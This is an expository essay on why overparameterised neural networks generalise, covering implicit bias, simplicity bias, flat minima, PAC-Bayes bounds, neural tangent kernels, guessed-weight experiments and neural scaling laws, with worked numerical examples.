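In the simplest case, a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, x = (1, 2), with the target 5. The weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit it exactly, as does every other point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. On a new input, (2, 1), those three sets of weights predict 4, 7 and 10.

Gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights by −ε(prediction − 5)x, which is always a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and the remaining error halves at each step as they approach (1, 2). This is the solution closest to zero, with a squared length of 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Gradient descent finds it without a penalty on large weights because it can only move in the direction of the training example. The same argument holds with many examples,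 since the weights are always some combination of them.

Researchers call this preference the implicit bias of gradient descent, and it depends on the details of training. If the weights start at (2, −1), where the prediction is also 0, gradient descent ends at (3, 1). A method that changes only the weight with the steepest slope, starting from zero, would end at (0, 2.5). The smallest solution is not always the right one. If the target depended only on the first input, (5, 0) would be correct.

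Classification works differently, because the usual error measure never reaches zero. For two classes it is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the model's score in favour of the correct label. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights lowers the error further, so the weights keep growing. Suppose two examples have scores of 10 and 20. Their effect on the weights is roughly proportional to e^(−10) and e^(−20), so the first counts about 22,000 times as much as the second. The examples nearest the boundary therefore determine its direction. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent converges to the one with the widest margin. A support vector machine finds the same boundary, but it is explicitly designed to maximise the margin.

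Convergence to the widest-margin direction is very slow. The distance from it shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the distance. This could explain why test accuracy sometimes keeps improving long after a model has fitted all its training examples.

The results for deep networks are weaker. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed in 2020 that, for a broad class of networks without biases, a slightly smoothed version of the margin, measured relative to the size of the weights, keeps growing once the training error is low enough. The weights then approach a direction that meets conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for the widest margin. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved a stronger result the same year, but only for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and under further assumptions.

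Theorists have also studied matrix factorisation, in which a program fills in the missing entries of a table by multiplying smaller tables together. Gradient descent from small starting values tends to find simple tables, in which a few patterns account for all the entries. At first they hoped to describe this as a preference for the smallest weights by some measure. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) cites a 2019 hypothesis by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues that no standard penalty captures the effect. That would make the bias of deep networks much harder to state and prove. Even where a preference for small weights exists, it does not guarantee good predictions, as Zhang's kernel experiment on MNIST showed.

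### Simplicity built into the architecture

The second explanation is that most parameter settings compute simple functions, so almost any method of finding a good fit will find a simple one. A single unit with two inputs shows how random weights can favour some functions over others. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both weights are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. There are 16 possible functions, since each of the four input pairs can be assigned either output. If both weights are positive, which happens a quarter of the time, the unit computes "x₁ or x₂". If both are negative, which is equally likely, it always outputs 0. Four other functions each occur an eighth of the time, and the remaining ten never occur.

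Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured this for larger networks in a 2019 paper. They used networks with seven binary inputs, which have 128 possible input combinations and so 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew the weights at random many millions of times and recorded each network's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones. They measured complexity by how well the string could be compressed, so a string that repeats one pattern counts as simpler than an irregular one. Some simple functions came up again and again, although the same function would almost certainly never have come up twice if all functions were equally likely. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

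Suppose two functions both fit the training data, and random weights produce the first with probability 2^(−20) and the second with probability 2^(−100). The first is then 2^80 times as common among random networks that fit the data. If the real pattern is simple, most of the networks that fit the data will be close to it.

Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez and two colleagues asked in 2021 whether gradient descent tends to find the same solutions as random sampling. For each pattern of predictions a network could make on a small set of test images, they compared how often stochastic gradient descent produces it with how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The two probabilities were closely related over many orders of magnitude. But nobody can find random weights that fit thousands of images by trial and error, so the group had to approximate the second probability.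 Peleg and Hein object that this approximation requires infinitely wide networks and so does not apply to practical ones.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) provides good evidence that the preference for simple functions also depends on the architecture. It reports that random networks that fit the training data still generalise under a different error measure, but not when the ordinary architecture is replaced with one that has no preference for simple functions. "Simple" here therefore means simple for a particular kind of network, and the preference helps only on problems that suit it. The parity function from the first section has a short description, yet it is hard for ordinary networks to learn from examples. Nobody has directly measured the simplicity of the function that sorts photographs into a thousand categories.

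### Flat minima

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that networks generalise well if they lie in a flat part of the error landscape. Near a minimum, moving a weight by δ raises the error by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature. Moving a weight by 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the error if the curvature is 2, but adds 1 if the curvature is 200. In a flat region, a few digits are enough to specify each weight, so the network has a short description. Flat regions also take up more of the space of possible weights, which makes them easier to hit by chance.

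Much of the evidence that flatter minima generalise better comes from varying the batch size in stochastic gradient descent. Small batches give noisier steps, which may knock the weights out of sharp minima. In 2017 Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches ended in sharper minima and did worse on new data. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports a small experiment of the same kind, in which the largest curvature differed by a factor of 11.8 between large and small batches and the test error by 1.61 percentage points. These experiments cannot show that flatness improves generalisation, because batch size might affect each separately.

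In 2021 Pierre Foret and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing gradient descent to search for weights surrounded by others that also give low error. The change improved accuracy on several image benchmarks. Another study computed about 40 measures of complexity for thousands of convolutional networks and found that measures of flatness were among the best predictors of generalisation. Many measures based on the size of the weights predicted it poorly.

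The main objection, which Laurent Dinh and colleagues published in 2017, is that a network's flatness can change while the function it computes stays the same. For example, suppose a network with one rectified unit, f(x) = v · max(0, ux), is trained to return 1 for the input 1. The weights u = 1, v = 1 and the weights u = 10, v = 0.1 define the same function, so they make the same predictions. If the loss is half the squared error, the largest curvature at a minimum is u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second. Increasing u while keeping uv = 1 can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp.

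So flatness alone cannot determine how well a function generalises. It could still be informative for comparing networks that started from similar weights and trained in similar ways, since gradient descent may never reach the lopsided versions. Researchers have also defined measures of flatness that this kind of rescaling does not affect. But a 2023 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that these measures did not reliably predict generalisation either, and that for some modern networks the sharper solutions generalised better.

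Small changes in architecture can also determine whether flat solutions generalise. Theorists have studied two-layer networks that learn whether exactly one of two particular inputs is on, with all other inputs irrelevant. Every flattest solution generalises if the first layer has no biases, but if it has them, at least one flattest solution gets every unseen example wrong.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

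A short description of a network can be turned into a guarantee about its test error. The previous section used the same margin, √(ln(40M)/(2n)), for all M classifiers, where n is the number of examples. One can instead assign each classifier a probability P before seeing the data and give it its own margin, √((ln(1/P) + ln 40)/(2n)). The probabilities must add up to no more than 1, so only a few classifiers can have a small margin.

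A natural choice is to fix a file format in advance and assign probability 2^(−b) to any classifier that takes b bits to store. With 60,000 training examples, a classifier that fits into 1,000 bits has a margin of 7.6 percentage points. A network with a million 32-bit weights, stored uncompressed, would have a margin of about 1,360 points, which is useless. The number of parameters therefore matters only if the network cannot be compressed.

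This kind of guarantee is consistent with the random-label experiment. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes at least 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information. The formula then gives a margin of at least 107 percentage points, which is too wide to guarantee anything about a network that memorised noise, whatever the network's size.

Trained networks seem to contain a lot of redundancy. Johannsen removed 90% of a network's weights and retrained the rest from their original starting values. The reduced network came within 1.15 percentage points of the full network's accuracy.

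PAC-Bayes bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning and Bayesian statistics, extend the idea from one classifier to a probability distribution over classifiers, produced by adding random noise to the network's weights before each prediction. The penalty ln(1/P) is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far this distribution is from one chosen before training. At a flat minimum, the distribution can be wide without raising the error, and a wider distribution has a smaller penalty, which gives the idea of flat minima a precise form.

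In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method to get the first useful guarantee for a modern overparameterised network. They trained a network with about 470,000 parameters on 55,000 MNIST digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted the noise to minimise the bound. The noisy network got 2.8% of the training digits wrong and had a penalty of about 5,100. The simple formula would give a bound of 2.8% + √(5,100/110,000), or about 24%. A sharper version gave 16.1%, while the error on the test digits was 3.4%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was above 100%.

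Later groups compressed much larger networks. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet, and in 2022 Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues improved the results. In 2024 Lotfi's group applied it to a language model the size of GPT-2, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from about 50,000 possible tokens.

| Year | Task | Guaranteed error at most | Error from guessing |
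|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MNIST digits in two groups | 16.1% | 50% |
| 2019 | ImageNet, one guess | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 90% |
| 2022 | ImageNet, one guess | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| 2024 | Next token of web text | 96.4% | 99.998% |

The language model's guarantee looks better when measured in the average number of bits needed to encode each token, the usual scale for such models. Guessing takes 15.6 bits, and the model was guaranteed to need no more than 12.1 on average. To get this guarantee, Lotfi's group restricted training so that a short list of numbers described all the changes to the weights. A second paper that year treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point and obtained guarantees better than guessing for a model with 70 billion parameters.

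These are real guarantees, which the older theory could not give for networks of this size. But most of the bounds are far above the actual error, and they apply to a compressed or noisy version of the network that people seldom use. If a trained network is compressible, the bound shows that it will generalise, but does not explain why gradient descent found a compressible network. Litman and Guo add that the penalty becomes small enough at practical scale only when researchers fit the starting cloud to the path of training, so the guarantee again depends on what gradient descent did.

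### Infinitely wide networks

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found a case in which they could work out the whole course of training. Suppose gradient descent takes a small step of size ε on one example, x′, where the network's output, f(x′), is wrong by e. The output on another input, x, then changes by −ε · e · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂w · ∂f(x′)/∂w, summed over all the weights w. If ε = 0.1, e = −2 and K = 0.5, the output on x rises by 0.1. K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly training on one input affects the output on another.

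In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change, which makes training hard to analyse. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width, with a standard scaling of the weights. In a hidden layer with a million units, each weight has to move by only about a thousandth of its starting size, because a million tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves like a model that is linear in its weights, and its error landscape is bowl-shaped, at least in the region that training explores.

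This result resolves the old worry about bad local minima for very wide networks, since gradient descent provably reaches zero training error. With squared error, the trained network makes the same predictions as a kernel method with kernel K, apart from an adjustment for its random starting function. Training first fits the patterns in the labels that match the strongest directions of K. After a training time of 5, a pattern with strength 1 has e^(−5), or 0.7%, of its error left, while a pattern with strength 0.01 has 95% left. Stopping early therefore leaves weak patterns mostly unlearned, and these often include much of the noise.

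But the weights barely move, so the hidden units still compute almost the same random features as before training. AlexNet's edge filters and the nationality unit in the family-tree network could not have formed in this limit. A deep network in this limit is in effect the kind of fixed kernel method that Bengio and LeCun had argued against in 2007. In 2019 Arora and colleagues tested the infinitely wide version of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It classified about 77% of the images correctly, which was very good for a kernel method but about 6 points below the same network at ordinary width.

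*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's useful limits the contrast between this "lazy" training and "rich" training, in which features change. Scaling the weights differently gives an infinite-width limit in which the features do change. This limit is much harder to solve than the lazy one, and theorists at first worked it out only for networks with one hidden layer.

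Litman and Guo try to keep the kernel approach while letting the kernel change. In their experiment, the change peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's original size and settled at 2.4 times, whereas in the infinite-width limit it would be close to zero. They add up the kernel's effect over all of training and separate the directions in which training reduced the error from those in which it had no effect. They prove that error left in the unaffected directions cannot change any prediction on new data. In the other directions, a real pattern pushes the weights the same way in every batch, while the randomness of the batches partly cancels out. Training for 100 times as long makes the effect of the pattern about 100 times as large but the effect of the randomness only about 10 times as large.

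This is a plausible account of how a network could fit noise without much harm. But Litman and Guo calculate the kernel's effect along a path that training has already taken, so one can't use their theory to predict which features a network will learn from photographs. The work is also a recent preprint.

### Networks found without gradients

If networks generalise because of the bias of gradient descent, networks found in some other way should generalise badly. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes an early test, in which a 13-layer convolutional network was trained with 11 gradient methods and two methods without gradients. The network generalised far better than a linear model with every method, although some methods did better than others.

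Chiang and colleagues went further by replacing training with guessing. Their program drew every weight at random and repeated this until the network classified all the training examples correctly. Networks found this way have no bias from gradient descent. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images.

Guessing works only for tiny training sets. Coin tosses would get 16 labels all right about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 labels about once in 4 billion. The group therefore used between 2 and 32 training images. On test images, the guessed networks did about as well as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, and much better than linear models. The group concluded that good solutions take up far more of the space of weights than bad ones, an explanation they called the volume hypothesis.

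The group compared only networks with a similar training error, after rescaling the weights so that a network could not lower its error just by having larger ones. They acknowledged that without this condition gradient descent would do much better, because most guessed networks fitted the training images only narrowly. On larger training sets, they tried searches that change one weight at a time or make random changes near the best solution so far. These also did about as well as gradient descent, but such searches have biases of their own, so the group did not count the results as direct support for the volume hypothesis.

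Peleg and Hein repeated the guessing experiment and found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang's group had started gradient descent from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which are unusually large. Large weights give large outputs, so as soon as the network classifies an image correctly, the error is close to zero and training almost stops. If the score for the correct class is ahead by 20, the remaining gradient is about two billionths of its maximum. Guessing does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number changes the size of LeNet's outputs but not which one is largest.

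They trained or guessed 2,000 networks on the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, gradient descent got 83.6% of the test images right on average, and guessing got 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent got 96.3%. They also ran gradient descent on guessed networks that already fitted the training images. Nearly all these networks improved, and they ended up about as good as networks trained normally.

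Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the networks. Making them wider improved the results of gradient descent but barely changed those of guessing. The chance of guessing a network that fits the data stayed the same. Wider networks trained by gradient descent had larger margins, so the benefit of extra width seems to come from the training method. Extra depth made guessed networks worse and trained ones either worse or no different. Peleg and Hein attributed this effect to the architecture because it appeared with both methods. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks do well when there is plenty of data.

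Their tests used at most a few dozen training images and two classes at a time, but the pattern held for three kinds of network. The effect of depth may depend more on the problem. For matrix factorisation, theorists have proved that guessed solutions get worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) took the question beyond tiny datasets by proving theorems instead of running experiments. Madhow and Wang studied what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks weights at random from all those that fit the training data. They assumed that some small network, w units wide and d layers deep, describes the true pattern. If the large network is W units wide and D layers deep, the randomly chosen network's error rate is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples.

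The proof counts the ways to hide the small network inside the large one. If the small network is 10 units wide and the large one 1,000, ten units in each layer can reproduce the small network while strongly negative biases switch off the other 990. The weights on connections leaving the switched-off units can then have any value, because those units output zero. These make up 99% of the weights between hidden layers. The rest must stay within narrow ranges, but each range has some width, so the settings that reproduce the small network fill a nonzero volume.

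Bad settings of the weights rarely fit all the training data. A network with a true error rate of 10% has a chance of only 0.9^1,000, or about 2 × 10^(−46), of getting 1,000 random examples right. With enough examples, the bad settings that still fit the data take up much less volume than the good ones. If the small network has 3 layers and the large one 10, then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The guarantee could therefore become useful with far fewer examples than the number of weights would suggest, although the constants and logarithms would raise the number of examples needed.

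The result is much weaker for noisy data. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the upper bound on the error is at best of the order of Wε, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% wrong labels, the bound is about 10, or 1,000%, which guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could use their learning rule in practice. They chose it because any success it has must come from the architecture.

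The implicit bias of gradient descent is not the only reason large networks generalise. In Peleg and Hein's main test, networks with guessed weights were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, so the architecture and the 16 training images were enough to produce a fairly good classifier. But gradient descent cut the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%, and only gradient descent clearly benefited from wider networks. The theorem in *Deep lifts* does not explain that benefit, because its bound gets worse as W grows. It shows only that extra width need not make generalisation much worse.

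The two explanations are also less separate than the experiments suggest. Gradient descent needs an architecture in which adjusting the weights step by step leads to a good solution, and the implicit bias in each theorem depends on the model as well as the training method. Nobody knows how much each contributes in a network like AlexNet, because the guessing experiment is infeasible at that scale. With 1,000 categories, random guesses would label just ten ImageNet pictures correctly once in 10^30 tries on average.

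## What present theory can and cannot predict

Researchers worked out the explanations in the previous section after they had seen the results. A harder test of a theory is to predict results before anyone runs the experiment, such as the test error of a particular network, the rate at which error falls with more data and compute, or the tasks a larger model will be able to do. So far, the rate is the only one of these that researchers can often forecast, mostly by extending measured curves.

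### The error of a particular network

Guarantees based on compression can be computed only after a network has been trained, so they cannot forecast its error. Simon and colleagues report that they can accurately predict the expected test error of infinitely wide networks with fixed features, using each network's kernel and the structure of the data. But ordinary networks learn their features, and the same calculation often overestimates how many examples they need. Nobody can yet calculate AlexNet's 18.2% error from its design and a collection of labelled photographs.

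Theory has predicted some other properties of training. The best step size for gradient descent normally shrinks as a network gets wider, so engineers had to search for it again at each size. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the starting weights and step sizes so that features keep changing even at infinite width. With this scaling, the best basic step size hardly depends on width, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a larger one. The theory strictly covers only infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

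Theorists can also explain a pattern in the curvature of the error landscape. When gradient descent uses all the training examples at every step, the largest curvature rises until it reaches about 2/ε, where ε is the step size, and then stays there. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom of a valley by 1 − εh, where h is the curvature. If ε is 0.02, the limit is 100. At a curvature of 110 the factor is −1.2, so each step overshoots to a point further up the other side, and these growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists have not yet explained why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

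### Measuring how error falls with data

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as training sets grow. Earlier measurements had each covered a single task, but theirs covered translation, language modelling, images and speech. They shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. For each subset, they trained networks of many sizes and tested the best one on the same held-out examples. The project took about 50 years of computing time on graphics cards.

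The results followed a scaling law, error ≈ a·N^(−b) + c, where N is the number of training examples, b sets how fast the error falls, a sets how high it starts, and c is a floor that more data cannot lower. The floor comes partly from wrong labels and questions with no certain answer, and partly from the limited capacity of a network of fixed size. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

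To fit the formula, one subtracts a trial value of c from each error and plots the logarithm of the result against the logarithm of N. The right c puts the points on a straight line with slope −b. Suppose small runs with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples give errors of 60%, 35% and 22.5%. Subtracting 10 percentage points leaves 50, 25 and 12.5, which halve with each tenfold increase in data. At 10 million examples, two more halvings leave 3.1, and adding back the 10 gives a predicted error of 13.1%. Assuming no floor (c = 0) and extending the line through the last two errors would give 9.3%. Small runs often leave c uncertain, and this matters more the further one extrapolates.

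Baidu's largest runs had not yet reached a floor, so the group fitted the best networks' results using only a and b. The last column of the table is calculated from b.

| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times as much |
| ImageNet, top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German to English translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
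| Predicting the next character | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but on most tasks the networks improved far more slowly. Better designs lowered the error curve but did not make it steeper. For example, two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words.

The law also fails when there is too little data. With fewer than about 25 images per category, networks trained on ImageNet did little better than guessing. With the largest training sets, some errors were higher than the law predicted, and the group closed much of the gap by tuning the networks again. That makes the law harder to refute, since one can always blame a bad result on poor tuning.

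### Extending the curve to large models

OpenAI used the same kind of formula to predict GPT-4's loss, with compute in place of the number of examples. Loss is the usual error measure for a language model. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the final loss on program code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. The company announced the prediction only after training had finished, so outsiders have to take its word for the timing.

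Extrapolation has also gone wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from such curves that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. They used the same compute as an earlier model with 280 billion parameters to train one with 70 billion on about four times as much text, and the smaller model did better. Each fitted law describes a particular way of training, and Kaplan's group had not adjusted the step size to the length of each training run.

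### Where the exponents come from

One theory is based on the number of independent ways, d, in which the data can vary. With N training photographs, the distance from a new photograph to the nearest training example shrinks like N^(−1/d). For d = 10, halving that distance requires 2^10 = 1,024 times as many examples. This would explain small exponents, but d is hard to measure for real data.

Another theory treats a language model's knowledge as many separate skills, some needed much more often than others. The model learns the common ones first. If the frequency of skills falls as a power law, the total error from the skills the model still lacks also falls as a power law.

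Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and calculated scaling exponents for real text. They argue that a model can use a token n places back only if it has seen enough text to distinguish a real correlation from chance. In a training set of P tokens, chance correlations have a size of about P^(−1/2), while real ones weaken with distance like n^(−β). The model can therefore look back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. As it looks further back, its uncertainty about the next token approaches a floor, and the excess above that floor shrinks like n^(−γ). Substituting P^(1/(2β)) for n shows that the loss above the floor falls like P^(−γ/(2β)).

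For a collection of simple stories written by language models, the group measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much training text, a model should be able to use context from 3.7 times as far back, and its loss above the floor should fall by 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The measured curves for models trained on each collection were consistent with these predictions.

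This is real progress, but the prediction still depends partly on experiment. Nobody can measure γ by counting, because almost every long sequence of words is unique, so the group estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, an assumption the group expects to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

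The tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can process more than 100,000. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations weakened at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the group used only the short-range rate. If the theory is right, the exponent should change once models are trained on enough text to use more distant tokens.

The structure of the data may not fully explain scaling laws. In 2026 Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling laws even in models trained on random walks through networks of points, where the data had no explicit power law. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, though they consider Cagnetta's work a step towards one.

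### Why a predicted loss does not reveal abilities

In 2023 Aaronson wrote that nobody understood deep learning in a way that "would let us predict which capabilities will emerge at which scale". A forecast of the loss gives little help, because the loss is averaged over all kinds of text and an improvement in arithmetic barely affects it.

The year before, Jason Wei and colleagues had collected tasks on which small language models scored about the same as random guessing and large ones did much better, and had called the ability to do these tasks emergent. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

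Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80%, 95% and then 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 60% and then 90%. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. When the researchers gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit, its scores improved smoothly.

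Their argument explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make abilities easy to forecast. Someone who wants a working program needs every token to be right, so the jump matters in practice. Before the larger model exists, a forecaster also has to find a score that improves smoothly, which is much easier to do afterwards. If the theory of separate skills is right, individual abilities could appear suddenly even while the total loss falls smoothly.

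OpenAI's own results were mixed. The company predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones at judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results and found that scores on individual tasks followed a predictable curve in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment could alter the pattern completely.

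### Whether there is still a puzzle

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, thinks the mystery of deep learning is exaggerated. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, he argues that a learner can safely choose from a huge range of functions if it favours simple ones and uses complicated ones only when the data require them. For example, a polynomial with many terms and heavier penalties on its higher powers can overfit benignly and show double descent, as a neural network can, and PAC-Bayes bounds apply to both. He accepts that networks are unusual in other ways, especially in how well they learn features.

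Wilson is right that good performance from a very large model does not contradict statistics. But his account does not let us predict the test error of a new design or the exponent of its scaling law. Researchers still have to train a network to find out how strongly it is biased toward functions that suit photographs.

Simon and colleagues agree that a preference for simple functions is part of the answer, and want to know how training produces it. They expect a theory resembling a branch of physics, which would predict averages over a whole network without following every weight. They call it learning mechanics and offer five kinds of evidence that it is emerging:

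| Evidence | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Models that can be solved exactly | Networks without curves in their units learn the strongest patterns first | A general solution for networks that have curves and learn features |
| Infinitely large networks | The scale of the output determines whether features change | Proof that real networks approximate these limits |
| Simple measured laws | Scaling laws | A reliable way to predict the exponents |
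| Rules for training settings | The best step size carries over from narrow to wide networks | Rules for all the other settings |
| Similar behaviour in different networks | Different image generators turn the same random noise into nearly identical images | An agreed measure of similarity |

Even so, they call present understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Besides the gaps in the table, their open problems include describing the structure of natural data, defining a "feature" precisely, identifying the kind of simplicity that networks tend toward, and explaining why some variants of gradient descent work better than others. Predicting which tasks a larger model will be able to do is not among their ten problems.

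Sceptics point out that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades, and that the systems theorists understand are far simpler than a language model. Simon's group replies that researchers now have many more regularities to explain, and that partial theories can be useful, as the rule for step sizes shows. This is a fair answer to the claim that theory is useless, but the successes mostly concern how training behaves. A sceptic can accept all of them and still doubt that anyone will explain why a network generalises or which features it will learn.

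Another objection is that the missing theory is a theory of data. Zhang's random-label experiment supports this, because whether the same network generalised depended only on the labels. Simon and colleagues think both theories are necessary.

Litman and Guo offer a general account of generalisation in their preprint of May 2026. They prove that, with squared error, the change in a network's predictions on new data is an exact linear function of the change in its predictions on the training data, but finding that function requires following the training run. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and an output that varies smoothly with the weights. The second assumption strictly excludes AlexNet, because its rectified units have a kink at zero. The argument that training suppresses noise also assumes that replacing a couple of training examples would barely change the relevant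 part of the gradient, which is close to assuming that the network does not memorise individual examples.

Litman and Guo's theory does lead to a testable rule, which is to change a weight only if μ² > σ²/(b − 1), where μ is the average of the weight's gradient over a batch, σ² is its variance and b is the number of examples in the batch. In a batch of 101 examples with σ = 0.3, an average gradient of 0.02 is too small and one of 0.04 is large enough. On a problem in modular arithmetic, a small transformer reached 95% accuracy on new examples after 5,950 steps with this rule and 29,450 without it. Litman and Guo ran this test themselves, along with two others in which ordinary training tends to fit noise. The results support the rule, but a filter for noisy gradients could help even if the rest of the theory were wrong.

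### What a forecast in 2010 would have needed

To foresee the breakthrough in image recognition, experts would have needed a theory that predicted the error of a large network trained on about a million photographs. AlexNet later reached a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest images, compared with 28.2% for the contest winner. If AlexNet followed the slope that Hestness and colleagues measured for later networks, its error would have been about 47% with an eighth of the training images, 33% with a quarter and 24% with half. The first two errors are higher than the winner's, but extrapolating from them predicts a clear win with the full set.

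The classical bound, √(d/n), had nearly the right slope. It shrinks by 29% each time the data double, about as much as an error with an exponent of 0.488. The match is probably a coincidence, since top-1 error fell more slowly. The bound was useless because it was too high, at about 680 percentage points for AlexNet. A useful theory would have had to predict both the height and the slope of the curve for a design that nobody had yet built, which no theory can do for photographs even now.

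Measuring the curve was more realistic. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", on up to a billion words of text. The programs' errors seem to have followed a power law. A vision group could have drawn the same kind of graph for a neural network in 2010, when the contest's 1.2 million labelled images became available. The group would have needed a graphics card and a design about as good as AlexNet's, and with 25 images per category even that design would probably have looked no better than guessing.
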